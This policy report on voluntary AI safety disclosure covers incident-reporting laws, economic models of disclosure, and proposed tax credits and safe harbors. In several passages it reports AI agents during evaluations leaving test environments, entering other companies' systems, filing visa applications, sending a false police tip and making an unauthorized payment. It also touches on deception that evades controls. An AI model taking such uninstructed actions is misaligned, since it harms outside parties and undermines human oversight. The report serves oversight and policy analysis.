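# Tax incentives and legal safe harbors for voluntary safety disclosure by AI developers

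## What must AI developers disclose about safety today, and what is left to their choice?

A frontier developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. It learns about the dangers of its models mainly from evaluations and from its own records of incidents and near misses. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do, including dangerous abilities such as breaking into computers. An incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or crossed a limit that its operator had set. A near miss is an event that could have become an incident. For example, a network block might stop an AI agent from reaching a machine outside its test. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps with tools such as a web browser. Nobody outside the company would notice the attempt, but the company could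 learn from it about the model and about how much depended on that one block.

Evaluations run on the developer's own computers and the logs stay there, so regulators, customers and independent researchers depend largely on what the developer tells them. Publishing safety information informs researchers and customers, but it also informs rivals, attackers and potential plaintiffs. Developers usually publish it in a system card, a document released with a model that describes its tests and behavior. Anthropic also publishes risk reports every three to six months and, according to its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), has begun to publish more frequent reports on particular behaviors.

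A developer's report to a regulator can stay confidential and so can include more detail, but the regulator may have the power to punish the developer. Other developers don't have that power, and they can check their own systems for any weakness the developer reports. They share information mainly through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. In March 2025 the Forum announced that its member firms had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern. This helps the members, but the information they share need not reach the public or a regulator.

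### What the law compels

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 (SB 53) is the model for American law on the subject. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, says the state trusts developers to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while government bodies gain the means to verify their claims. New York and Illinois have followed with similar frameworks. The European Union instead placed a duty to report serious incidents in its AI Act, a general law on artificial intelligence. The table gives the incident-reporting duties in California, New York and the EU, with the two state laws as enacted.

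| Law | Who must report | What, and to whom | Deadline | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | "Critical safety incidents", to the Office of Emergency Services | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | $1 million per violation, for developers with yearly revenue above $500 million |
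| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Large frontier developers | Safety incidents, to the state | 72 hours after the developer determines that one occurred | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Serious incidents, to the EU's AI Office | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code of practice sets 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

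California also requires large developers to publish a framework for handling catastrophic risks and, with each new frontier model, a report that summarizes their risk assessments. They must also send the Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from using their models inside the company.

How much all this brings out depends on the definitions, and they are narrow. California's statute recognizes four kinds of critical safety incident:

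- access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or theft of them, that results in death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the statute sets at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single event;
- loss of control over a model that causes death or injury;
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls, outside a test meant to provoke such behavior, in a way that demonstrates materially greater catastrophic risk.

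Only deception can qualify without injury or enormous damage. The EU definition is also based on harm: death or serious damage to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental rights. The AI Act also exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model reaches the market. It is debatable whether that exemption still applies when a model under test acts on someone else's live website.

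That leaves much to the developer's choice. Neither the Californian nor the European definition covers near misses as such, or most internal testing failures that harm nobody. California requires a summary of evaluation results, but companies can keep the full results, the test conditions and any runs the summary omits to themselves, and may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details. Ziosi and the other contributors to the Carnegie report, who generally favor the law, say California still needs to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. They also consider it unsettled which companies the law should cover and how officials should sort incoming reports.

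### What came out in 2026, and when

Two sets of events in 2026 show how much can happen where disclosure is voluntary. Both began when AI agents took actions on outside computer systems that nobody had told them to take.

In late July OpenAI disclosed that an agent under evaluation had left its test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the episode lasted five days. OpenAI published its full technical report on August 26. Anthropic meanwhile searched its records and on July 30 reported three cases in which its Claude models had gained unauthorized access to third parties' systems during security evaluations.

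A fourth case took longer to find because a good-faith first search missed it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) recounts that this search covered roughly 141,000 transcripts, the logs of what a model did in a session, but left out a set containing a serious incident from January. Staff noticed the omission in August while assembling material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first scan flagged, and found nothing else of similar or worse severity.

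In a follow-up letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, members of Congress asked again whether anyone at Anthropic or at Irregular, an AI security firm, had observed anomalous activity in the test environments before July 23. According to the letter, Anthropic's earlier reply had not addressed this question. A letter from members of Congress does not oblige a company to answer.

On September 16, OpenAI disclosed six more safety incidents and a procedure for disclosing future ones (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). Any employee may flag a suspected case for review by the safety and alignment teams. OpenAI is to publish cases that are ready for disclosure within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within twelve. Complex cases, which typically involve third parties, take longer. If the reviewers decide against disclosure, an employee who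 disagrees can appeal to senior leadership. Kai Chen, a research lead at OpenAI, told the reporters that no industry-wide framework with explicit disclosure standards existed and that the company was acting voluntarily, which means OpenAI can change the procedure.

A month later the company's disclosure page listed 19 incidents. Most dated from May or June, and OpenAI had found or disclosed them only months afterward (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). The four newest entries all dated from June, and OpenAI did not learn of three of them until August or September. It rated two of the four as critical. Press accounts differ on the list's earliest incident. Forlini dates it to January, but Fried and Sabin had already reported one from the previous October.

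In the second set of events, Anthropic published a report on October 9 about unintended model actions, some of which involved websites of federal, state and local agencies. The company did not name the organizations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Two became known the same day. A State Department official told Curi, Caputo and Fried (*Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, 2026) that a model under test had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's public website. The department had processed none of them. The Philadelphia police announced that an Anthropic model had submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a tip website, where it was marked as spam. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), an Associated Press story in Fortune, identifies the model as Claude Haiku 4.5 and describes the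 filing of government forms as a separate incident.

The dates for the tip below come from The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026).

| Incident (all 2026) | Event | Detection | First known notice outside the company | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visa applications, Anthropic | One in May, 19 in August | Late September | October 8, State Department | October 9 |
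| False murder tip, Anthropic | July 18 | September 28 | October 7, police | October 9 |
| Fourth case of unauthorized access, Anthropic | January | August | By September 9 | September 9 |
| Unauthorized cryptocurrency payment, OpenAI | June 26 | September | By mid-October | Mid-October |

The police department called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". Anthropic took 72 days to notice the false tip and another nine to tell the police. A reward for reporting, or protection from its consequences, can shorten the nine days and can lead a company to report when it otherwise would not. It can shorten the 72 days only if it also gives the company a reason to look for such incidents.

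The short second interval supports only limited conclusions, because the table leaves out any incident that a developer found and chose not to publish. *Frontier AI 'Incidents' go from a Trickle to a Flood* (Parekh, 2026) gives some sense of the possible scale, citing a September Axios report that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected behavior. Many of those are probably trivial, so the difference between tens of thousands and 19 is not a measure of concealment. For now, however, developers' own employees decide which episodes matter. Anthropic may well be right that the actions in its October report had "minimal real-world impact", but the company was assessing itself and withheld much of the detail that an outsider would need to check the claim.

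The most recent incident on OpenAI's page, however, took place on October 6 and was public by October 16. By then OpenAI had extended its monitoring for misbehavior to all evaluations and all reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. This is consistent with companies disclosing incidents faster once they monitor for them, though a single case proves little.

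### The federal instruction of October 2026

Until that October the Trump administration had relied on self-regulation and voluntary frameworks. The administration's new task force on advanced AI, which it calls "super intelligence", or SI, responded to Anthropic's disclosures the day they became public. In a statement to Axios, the leaders of the Super Intelligence Force said that companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and repair any harm, and that the process was "not optional". The instruction applied to every AI company. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, called it a rare effort by the administration to exert more power over these firms.

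The statement's legal force is doubtful. It cites no statute and refers to a memorandum of understanding with the leading developers. Curi and colleagues noted that the memorandum left enforcement and penalties unclear. President Trump had described the accord that AI executives signed in September as "morally binding", which is weaker than legally binding. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, helps lead the task force, but the statement does not invoke the commission's enforcement powers. It warns that the government will not tolerate "delayed notification", but a developer's lawyer would have to guess what that means in practice and which events count, because the statement never defines an incident.

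The task force held its first formal meeting on October 15 and adopted a charter that gives it 120 days, until about mid-February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology. Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the task force assigned Emil Michael, a Pentagon undersecretary, to design a reporting system that would give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards) and similar problems. The meeting did not discuss new laws or rules, according to a White House account that Bloomberg obtained.

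A day later, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued ten voluntary practices for companies that train or evaluate highly capable agents. The last three concern reporting: coordinating with affected parties, notifying the government and sharing information publicly. The agencies' *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) defines a control incident as an occurrence in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the policies, controls or security measures their operator imposed to define the task or to maintain human oversight. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the action. If an outsider manipulates an agent with a planted instruction, the agencies do not treat the agent's own conduct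 as the primary cause. A control near miss is an occurrence that did not become a control incident but carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of doing so.

These definitions are much broader than the state and European ones, because a control incident counts whether or not it affects anyone outside the company. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) observes that the visa filings look a lot like a control incident. But on a plain reading of SB 53, they would probably not count as a critical safety incident, since nobody was hurt and nothing public suggests deception of the kind the statute describes. The broadest definition in American policy is therefore in a document that no company has to follow, while the laws that carry fines cover only the most serious events.

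The guidance gives companies channels for reporting incidents and near misses to the three agencies, but no reason to use them. Hoefer points out that a candid report describing what failed and what the engineers knew at the time could be as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to anyone trying to prevent the next failure. Legal relief for companies that report was under discussion by November 2026. That month, NIST listed the sharing of incident information as an area for future work in its *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026).

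Voluntary disclosure is safety information that a developer gives to government, peers or the public when no law requires it. Governments that want more of it can pay for it or make it less risky. A tax credit reduces the tax a company owes, and is worth its full amount to a company that owes at least that much. A subsidy, such as a grant, is a payment that a company can receive whether or not it owes tax. The legal tools are all safe harbors, rules that shield a party from stated legal consequences if it meets stated conditions. Penalty relief reduces or waives a regulator's fine for a violation that the company reports itself. A use restriction prevents the authorities from using a report as evidence, or as grounds to start enforcement, against the company that made it. Civil immunity protects the company from lawsuits by people it harmed.

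## Why would a developer keep an incident or a test result to itself?

A well-known argument in economics implies that a developer would disclose both even if no law required it. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of the argument in 1981. They considered a seller who knows the quality of a product and can prove it to buyers at no cost. Buyers know the seller has this information, so they take silence as a sign of poor quality. Sellers of decent products then disclose to avoid suspicion, and each disclosure makes silence look worse for the remaining sellers, a process economists call unraveling.

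Suppose that models score from 1 to 5 on a safety evaluation, that each score is equally common, and that customers pay more for safer models. If every developer stayed silent, customers would assume the average, 3. A developer with a 4 or a 5 would therefore gain by publishing. Customers would then infer that a silent developer has a 1, 2 or 3 and lower their estimate to 2, so developers with a 3 would publish too. The estimate for the rest would fall to 1.5, and developers with a 2 would also publish. Only developers with a 1 would have no reason to publish, and customers could infer their score from their silence.

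### Where the argument breaks down

In practice disclosure has a cost. In 1983 Robert Verrecchia modeled a manager deciding whether to release information that will affect the market price of a company's assets. Release carries a proprietary cost, such as the advantage it gives rivals. In her slides on the paper, Christina Zhu explains that the manager releases news above a certain quality and withholds the rest. As Richarson (2001) summarizes the result in *Discretionary Disclosure*, the higher the cost, the better the news must be before the manager releases it.

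Suppose a developer in the example loses the equivalent of 1.2 points by publishing. Developers with a 5 still publish, followed by those with a 4, which lowers the estimate for the others to 2. A developer with a 3 would be left with 1.8 if it published, so it stays silent and the unraveling stops. With a loss of 2.2 points, the unraveling never begins, because even a developer with a 5 does better by staying silent and being assumed average.

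Zhu also notes that proprietary costs can fall over time, which could explain why some bad news comes out late. A developer loses less by describing a weakness in a model it has already replaced, but by then the warning is less useful to everyone else. According to Richarson, Verrecchia later found that companies withhold less when their information is more precise, because withholding it then hurts them more. AI evaluations are often imprecise. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), requested by Governor Gavin Newsom, noted that the evaluation of AI still lacked a rigorous science. If Verrecchia's finding applies to AI developers, better tests would lead them to disclose more results even without a reward.

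A company may also stay silent because it has nothing to disclose. Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that this possibility lets companies with bad news stay silent without revealing it. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, use the same mechanism and describe such companies as riding "on the coattails" of those that never tested. Suppose publishing is free again, but half of the developers never ran the evaluation. Customers would then credit a silent developer with a score of about 2.6. Developers that scored 1 or 2 would benefit from staying silent, while customers would underrate the untested developers, whose models would average 3 if tested.

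Incidents fit this pattern even better than test scores do. Outsiders cannot distinguish a developer that searched its logs and found nothing from one that never searched, or from one that found something serious and kept quiet. The late discoveries at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 show that ignorance is a realistic explanation for silence. An innocent developer would like to prove that it has nothing to report. A state that can compel testimony might be able to establish this, although Polinsky and Shavell assume that a private auditor could not.

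Unraveling also requires an audience that infers bad news from silence. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this in a laboratory game in which a sender could reveal private information to a receiver. Senders disclosed favorable information and withheld unfavorable information. Many receivers were not skeptical enough about undisclosed information, at least without repeated feedback. Senders seem to have anticipated this, since their beliefs about how receivers would act were accurate on average and closely tracked how much they withheld.

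AI customers seldom learn afterward what a developer knew, so they get little feedback of this kind. Regulators and large corporate buyers are probably harder to fool, but even a few trusting customers may weaken a developer's incentive to disclose. *Products Liability, Signaling and Disclosure* finds this effect in a theoretical model where a small fraction of buyers always assume that a product is safe.

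Jin and colleagues gave each sender a single fact to reveal or hide, but a developer may have dozens of evaluation results. *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning* extends the question to senders who hold verifiable information about several attributes. These senders can disclose selectively, reporting the harmless or flattering part of what they know and withholding the rest. A reader of a long system card has to notice that a test is missing before they can ask why it is missing.

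### What developers stand to lose

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) lists four obstacles to reporting. Rivals could exploit commercially sensitive details, news of an incident could damage the developer's reputation, and the report could expose the developer to legal liability. The developer may also be unwilling to take these risks without assurance that its competitors will take them too. Kolt did this work at Google DeepMind, where two of his co-authors were based, so the list draws on some inside knowledge. These reasons are plausible, but the paper does not measure how much each one matters.

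Reputation gives a developer a reason to stay silent only because unraveling fails, meaning that customers don't already assume the worst about a silent developer. If they did, an honest report could not lower their opinion further. Liability gives even a developer that everyone distrusts a reason not to write down what went wrong, because an engineer's written account may be very useful as evidence in court, while customers' suspicion is of little use there.

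Kolt and colleagues propose a reporting system that would reduce several of these concerns. Only the government would receive details of how developers train and deploy their models. Developers would share risk assessments, incidents, near misses and safeguards with other participating developers and independent experts as well. An incident report would describe the hazardous use of the model but not its architecture or training data. Other developers would receive some reports without the reporting company's name, though they might guess it from the type of evaluation.

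Only developers that contribute information would receive any, which addresses the worry about competitors. Developers could also commit jointly in advance and pay a sort of bond, refunded in stages as long as they took part in good faith. These measures don't protect developers from lawsuits, so Kolt and colleagues also suggest legislation that would create safe harbors modeled on those in environmental and financial regulation, along with sanctions for negligent or deliberate misreporting.

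Bommasani and colleagues give less weight to the commercial obstacle. They argue that developers can publish what their competitors already know with little harm to their business, and can give more sensitive material to a government that keeps it secure. They cite the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rated 14 major developers on what they made public. The average score was 47% for information about risks and 31% for information about measures to reduce them. Low scores don't show that disclosing more would have done little commercial harm. But if Bommasani and colleagues are right that the industry could be more open without giving up trade secrets, the need to protect those secrets only partly explains why developers don't disclose more. Paying developers to overcome that obstacle would then partly reward disclosures that do their business little harm.

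### How a duty to disclose can discourage testing

A legislature could require developers to disclose what they know, but Kolt and colleagues warn that a duty to disclose safety test results may deter some developers from testing rigorously. Polinsky and Shavell analyzed the economics of that problem for consumer products.

In one model, a company does not know how much harm its product causes but can pay to find out. If disclosure is voluntary, the company publishes a good result and withholds a bad one, whereas mandatory disclosure requires it to publish any result. Testing is therefore worth more to companies when disclosure is voluntary, so more of them test.

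An example from an appendix to their paper illustrates this. Nine in ten potential buyers value a product at $5, and the rest value it at $7. The product costs nothing to make. It has an 80% chance of causing each buyer $4 of harm and a 20% chance of causing $6, and the company does not compensate them.

- **No test.** Buyers expect $4.40 of harm. The company charges 60 cents, everyone buys, and it earns 60 cents per potential buyer.
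- **Test with mandatory disclosure.** After a good result the company charges $1 and everyone buys. After a bad result only the tenth buyer is willing to pay $1, which comes to 10 cents per potential buyer. The average is 82 cents, so the test is worth 22 cents.
- **Test with voluntary disclosure.** After a bad result the company says nothing and still earns about 60 cents. The average is now 92 cents, and the test is worth about 32 cents.

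A company will run a test that costs 25 cents per potential buyer only if it is free to hide a bad result, in which case the test is worth at least 32 cents per potential buyer. The test is worth more once buyers grow wary of companies that disclose no result, because untested companies then earn less and a good result makes a bigger difference.

Polinsky and Shavell conclude that either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better for society. Mandatory disclosure makes companies reveal the bad news they have, while voluntary disclosure leads them to learn more and publish more good news. If a company has to pay for all the harm it causes, however careful it was, buyers no longer need to know the risk and the two rules have the same effect. If it pays only when it was negligent, companies take enough care to escape liability and the trade-off remains.

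The model fits AI only in part. It favors voluntary disclosure because more good news comes out, but a regulator needs to learn about dangers. The harm in the model falls on buyers, whereas the false murder tip and the visa applications of 2026 affected people who had bought nothing. Companies in the model also decide how carefully to make the product before they learn the test result, so they cannot use a bad result to improve it. A developer that can repair a dangerous AI model has a reason to test even if it must disclose the results. Bommasani and colleagues add that developers already produce much of the relevant information for internal use. A duty to disclose only the tests developers already run would probably discourage few of them. A duty that also covered optional searches, such as going through millions of old transcripts to look for incidents, would be more likely to discourage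 those searches.

### What a lighter fine can do

Penalty relief leaves the duty in place but makes it cheaper for a company to admit a violation. The standard analysis is by Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*. An authority examines people or companies at random, with probability *p*, and imposes a fine *s* on any violator it finds. It then offers a smaller fine, *r*, to anyone who reports a violation. A violator who cares only about the average cost will report if

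*r* ≤ *p* × *s*

A violator with a 10% chance of being caught and fined $1 million faces an expected fine of $100,000. If the authority charges $100,000 for a reported violation, the violator pays the same on average whether it reports or not, so breaking the law is no more attractive than before. But the authority no longer needs to examine violators who report themselves.

Suppose that 200 out of 1,000 companies break a rule and that each examination costs $50,000. Without self-reporting, the authority examines 100 companies at a cost of $5 million and catches about 20 violators. With self-reporting, all 200 violators report, and the authority examines a tenth of the remaining 800 companies for $4 million. Expected revenue from fines is $20 million either way. Self-reporting therefore saves the authority $1 million and lets it learn of ten times as many violations, which may well matter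 more than the savings to a government that wants to know about AI incidents. Kaplow and Shavell add that early notice of something like a toxic spill can help limit the damage.

The discount has to be large. If the chance of detection is 10%, the discount must be 90%, and a regulator that offered to halve the fine would hear only from companies that expected to be caught anyway. Kaplow and Shavell thought the reductions offered in practice were often too modest. A complete waiver brings in reports but makes violations cheaper. The right discount also depends on timing, because a company that confesses after investigators have gathered evidence gives up less than one that confesses before they start.

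Handling reports also costs money. At a 10% chance of detection, each report saves a tenth of the cost of an examination, but in nine cases out of ten the authority has to process a payment it would not otherwise have collected. Self-reporting therefore saves money only if an examination costs more than nine times as much as processing a payment. This is a reason not to ask developers for a formal report on every odd episode, since there may be tens of thousands of them.

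Some violators will stay silent even under a well-designed scheme. They may underestimate the risk of detection or know that theirs is unusually low. Others may not realize they have broken a rule. The model also covers only the penalties the authority can impose, and a violator that reports may have to pay far more in a lawsuit.

### A worked example

A developer that weighs only its own interests will report an incident if

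subsidy + expected fine avoided > added lawsuit exposure + commercial and reputational cost

In a hypothetical case, a developer has had an incident that broke a rule, and nobody outside the company has noticed. The regulator has a 10% chance of discovering it and would then impose a fine of $1 million. If the incident becomes known, the resulting lawsuits will cost the developer $22.2 million on average. The developer already faces a 10% risk of those lawsuits if it stays silent, so reporting the incident raises its expected lawsuit costs by 90% of that amount, or about $20 million.

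Without any protection, reporting turns a 10% chance of the fine into a certainty, which raises the developer's expected cost by $900,000. Full penalty relief removes the fine, saving the developer the $100,000 it would expect to pay in fines if it kept quiet. That saving offsets 0.5% of the added lawsuit exposure. The discount that Kaplow and Shavell recommend would offset none of it, because a developer that reports would still pay the whole expected fine. A use restriction also leaves the developer no better off than silence, because the regulator could still discover the incident independently and impose the fine.

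The table shows what each further measure would have to achieve if it were the only one added to full penalty relief. The last column assumes that a report would also add $2 million to the developer's expected loss of business and reputation. As before, this counts only the loss beyond what the developer would expect from the 10% risk it runs by staying silent.

| Added measure | Needed if a report adds only lawsuit exposure | Needed if it also adds $2 million in lost business and reputation |
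|---|---|---|
| Subsidy or tax credit | More than $19.9 million per report | More than $21.9 million per report |
| Civil immunity | Must remove more than 99.5% of the added exposure | Not enough: even complete immunity leaves a gap of $1.9 million |
| Confidentiality | Less than a 0.5% chance that the report gets out | Less than a 0.45% chance |
| Better detection | About a 96% chance that the regulator finds the incident anyway | About 96% |

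Better detection encourages developers to report incidents mainly by reducing how much a report adds to their exposure to lawsuits. A developer that expects an incident to come out anyway adds little to that exposure by reporting it. Even so, penalty relief makes reporting the better choice only when discovery is almost certain.

A subsidy of $20 million per incident would be expensive, and it would reward developers for having incidents. If developers also had complete immunity, a payment of just over $1.9 million would be enough in the last column. But immunity leaves the people who were harmed to bear the losses, and it may make developers less careful.

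The result depends heavily on the fine, which is assumed here to be California's maximum. Under the EU's AI Act, a developer with a worldwide turnover of $10 billion could face a fine of $300 million, so a 10% chance of that fine has an expected cost of $30 million. Full penalty relief alone would then outweigh the added lawsuits. But a regulator need not impose the maximum, and a developer that expected a much smaller fine would value the relief less.

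A near miss harms nobody, so usually no one can sue the developer for damages. Often there is no violation either, and so no penalty to waive. The developer's remaining reasons to stay quiet are the risk of commercial and reputational damage and the staff time needed to write the report. A modest subsidy or a promise of confidentiality could be enough to offset these.

### Risks that developers want exposed, and risks they do not

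Bommasani and colleagues cite some evidence that people often fail to report even when the law requires it, for example with adverse reactions to vaccines. They expect reporting systems to work better for what they call "common interest risks", where those who report share an interest in making the problem known. For other risks, they suggest incentives such as safe harbors.

Jailbreaks are a common interest risk because, as Bommasani and colleagues note, one that works against one model can work against many others. A developer that reports a jailbreak does not admit to being worse than its rivals, and it benefits if they report the ones they find. Each developer would still prefer to receive such reports without writing any. Kolt and colleagues' rule that only contributors receive information is meant to prevent such free-riding, so for these risks, access to other developers' reports could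 provide much of the incentive that a subsidy would.

Little of that applies when a developer failed to watch its own agents. If a company took ten weeks to notice that its model had sent a false tip to the police, the embarrassment and any legal consequences of disclosure fall on that company alone, while its rivals can learn from the mistake too. The same is true of an evaluation in which one model did much worse than its competitors. In these cases, the right-hand side of the inequality is large and the developer gets little in return for disclosing. Many incidents combine both kinds of risk, such as a flaw in widely used testing software that caused damage because one company had switched off an alarm. Left to itself, a developer will tend to report the software flaw but not that it had switched off the alarm.

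A developer cannot report what it has not recorded, whatever the incentive, so Bommasani and colleagues say that those who report must be equipped to monitor for the events in question. They would start with a narrow set of reportable harms and widen it with experience. Reporting would be mandatory for developers and voluntary for users. They also suggest a reward other than money or immunity, which is to exempt developers from some mandatory reports if they test a model sufficiently before release and publish a summary of the results. This would give developers a reason to test, whereas a duty to disclose alone may discourage testing. But developers would write the summaries themselves and could leave out tests that went badly.

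## How would a tax credit buy disclosure?

Proposals to give AI developers tax incentives start from research spending and add disclosure as a condition. In March 2025 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation set out such a plan in a two-page memo, *AI Security Tax Incentive*. A developer would receive a tax credit equal to 25% of its investment in research on AI security and responsible development. The group argued that commercial pressure leads companies to put speed ahead of safety, and cited OpenAI, which in 2023 promised 20% of its computing power to a new safety team and disbanded the team less than a year later.

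Economic theory offers some support for a subsidy. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a company that supplies a language model to several competing businesses. The supplier may spend too little on safety because its customers keep part of the benefit. The paper covers everyday errors, such as a travel agency's chatbot giving bad legal advice, but not catastrophic risks.

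To claim the proposed credit, a developer would have to:

- spend more on qualifying research than it did the year before;
- publish the findings, with redactions where security requires them;
- maintain a public safety framework that covers matters such as risk assessment and incident response.

The Treasury and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) would run the scheme and could consult NIST and the Federal Trade Commission. The credit would expire after ten years, partly to make Congress review it. Eight fields would qualify, including security, alignment (making models act as people intend), data privacy and human-AI collaboration. This wide range includes some work that also makes a product easier to sell.

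Axios reported that the group was urging Republicans to put the credit in the 2025 reconciliation package, a budget bill that the Senate can pass by simple majority. Congress passed the package that July without the credit, and no member appears to have introduced it since. A House bill from February 2026 includes an AI tax credit, but it would pay for training workers, according to FedScoop's *House bill seeks AI workforce tax credits, agency-led outreach*.

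### What $40 million of research would earn

In *AI Security Tax Incentives*, Haykel explained the group's plan with an invented developer, Matrix, which earns $1 billion before tax and spends $40 million on qualifying research. He took 25% of the $40 million and called that $10 million "the tax-exempt portion". That phrase describes a tax deduction, which is worth less than a credit of the same size. A $10 million credit would cut Matrix's $210 million federal tax bill by $10 million, whereas exempting $10 million of its income from the 21% tax would save it only $2.1 million.

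The rule that spending must grow also leaves it unclear whether the credit covers the full amount or only the increase. Haykel's formula applies the 25% to the whole $40 million, but he also wrote that the rule ensures the credit rewards new investment. If Matrix had spent $36 million the year before and the credit covered only the increase, it would receive 25% of $4 million, or $1 million. The table compares the two designs for a developer that spent $36 million last year.

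| Spending this year | Credit if all spending qualifies | Credit if only the growth qualifies |
|---|---|---|
| $30 million | $0 | $0 |
| $36 million | $0 | $0 |
| $36.1 million | $9.025 million | $25,000 |
| $40 million | $10 million | $1 million |
| $50 million | $12.5 million | $3.5 million |

In the middle column, the last $100,000 of spending brings in $9 million. A developer that had planned to spend $30 million could add just over $6 million, collect about $9 million and come out ahead even if the extra research were useless. So could any developer that had planned to spend more than $27 million. A developer could also gain by moving spending between years. If it spends $40 million every year, it gets no credit because its total never rises. If it alternates between $30 million and $50 million, it spends the same amount overall and collects $12.5 million every second year.

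A credit that covers only growth in spending removes the cliff but leaves a weak incentive. An extra dollar of research this year earns a 25-cent credit but raises next year's baseline by a dollar, which cuts next year's credit by 25 cents if spending keeps growing. The developer gains little more than the use of 25 cents for a year. Congress could reduce both problems by basing the baseline on average spending over several earlier years, as one version of the existing federal research credit does.

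### Credits for buyers and penalties for failures

Eyal-Cohen and Arbel, law professors at the University of Alabama, propose a broader scheme in *Racing to Safety* (2026). They write that AI labs spend tens to hundreds of times as much on capability as on safety. Their scheme would create one tax credit for safety research and another for people and businesses that buy secure AI products. It would also recapture tax benefits from unsafe developers and spend the proceeds on public safety research.

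Doron Narotzki, a tax scholar at the University of Akron, described the details in a review of their 2025 draft. The research credit would cover alignment work, tests of how well systems withstand attack, methods for understanding how a model reaches its decisions, and staff training in secure design. Buyers would earn their credit on systems that meet standards such as those of NIST or the International Organization for Standardization. The government would take back a developer's tax benefits if the developer's system later caused a significant safety failure. Developers would also pay a surcharge for preventable risks.

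In *Catalytic Regulation*, Arbel (2026) uses 10% per token as an example rate for the buyer's credit. Developers usually charge by the token, which is a small piece of text. Arbel cites as precedent the tax advantage for energy-efficient products, which led foreign manufacturers to redesign what they sold in the United States. A safety credit could similarly reach developers that Congress cannot easily regulate.

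Both professors expect some developers to relabel ordinary product work as safety research. A summary of their draft, *Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future* (2025), lists three safeguards: the IRS would apply its experience of judging research claims, require detailed safety documentation and use industry benchmarks as they emerge. Arbel adds outside attestation and audits. He also doubts that a developer would build an elaborate scheme to divert a modest subsidy into capability research, since it already has strong reasons to fund that research and the scheme would put its reputation at risk. But a developer needs no elaborate scheme to claim the credit for work it was going to do anyway, and the IRS may lack the expertise to object.

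Taking back the credit after a safety failure could also discourage disclosure. Suppose a developer has claimed $10 million a year for three years and then has a serious incident that nobody outside the company has noticed. Reporting it would put $30 million at risk, in addition to any lawsuits. A government that wanted reports would do better to take the money back when a developer conceals a failure, rather than whenever one occurs. The credit would then work somewhat like the refundable bond that Kolt and colleagues proposed.

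### The political case for rewards

Arbel argues for tax credits mainly because Congress might pass them. He wrote in April 2026 that American policymakers saw AI largely as a contest with China and that industry had successfully portrayed even light rules as a burden on American companies. A developer can ignore a credit at no cost, and senators can support one without voting to restrict anybody. Arbel also sees credits as preparation for regulation. Nobody yet knows which safety practices the law should require, and subsidized research could help identify them.

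Tax measures also have a procedural advantage. Faivre and Cen (2026) point out in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* that reconciliation lets Congress pass major tax bills without the supermajority needed to overcome a filibuster. However, senators can use the Byrd rule to strike provisions whose effect on the budget is merely incidental. A tax credit alone would probably survive such a challenge, but if it came with a detailed duty to disclose test results, that duty might not.

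Events in 2026 weakened Arbel's premise that mandates were out of reach. In June a House Republican introduced a bill that would require developers to report serious safety failures (PYMNTS, 2026, *House Republican Introduces Bill Requiring AI Firms to Report Serious Safety Incidents*). In September OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory testing and incident reporting (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). A month later Anthropic was promoting its own bill, which would let the government block the release of an exceptionally dangerous model (Deccan Chronicle, 2026, *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers*). Congress may pass none of these proposals, but large developers were asking for rules that Arbel had expected industry to resist.

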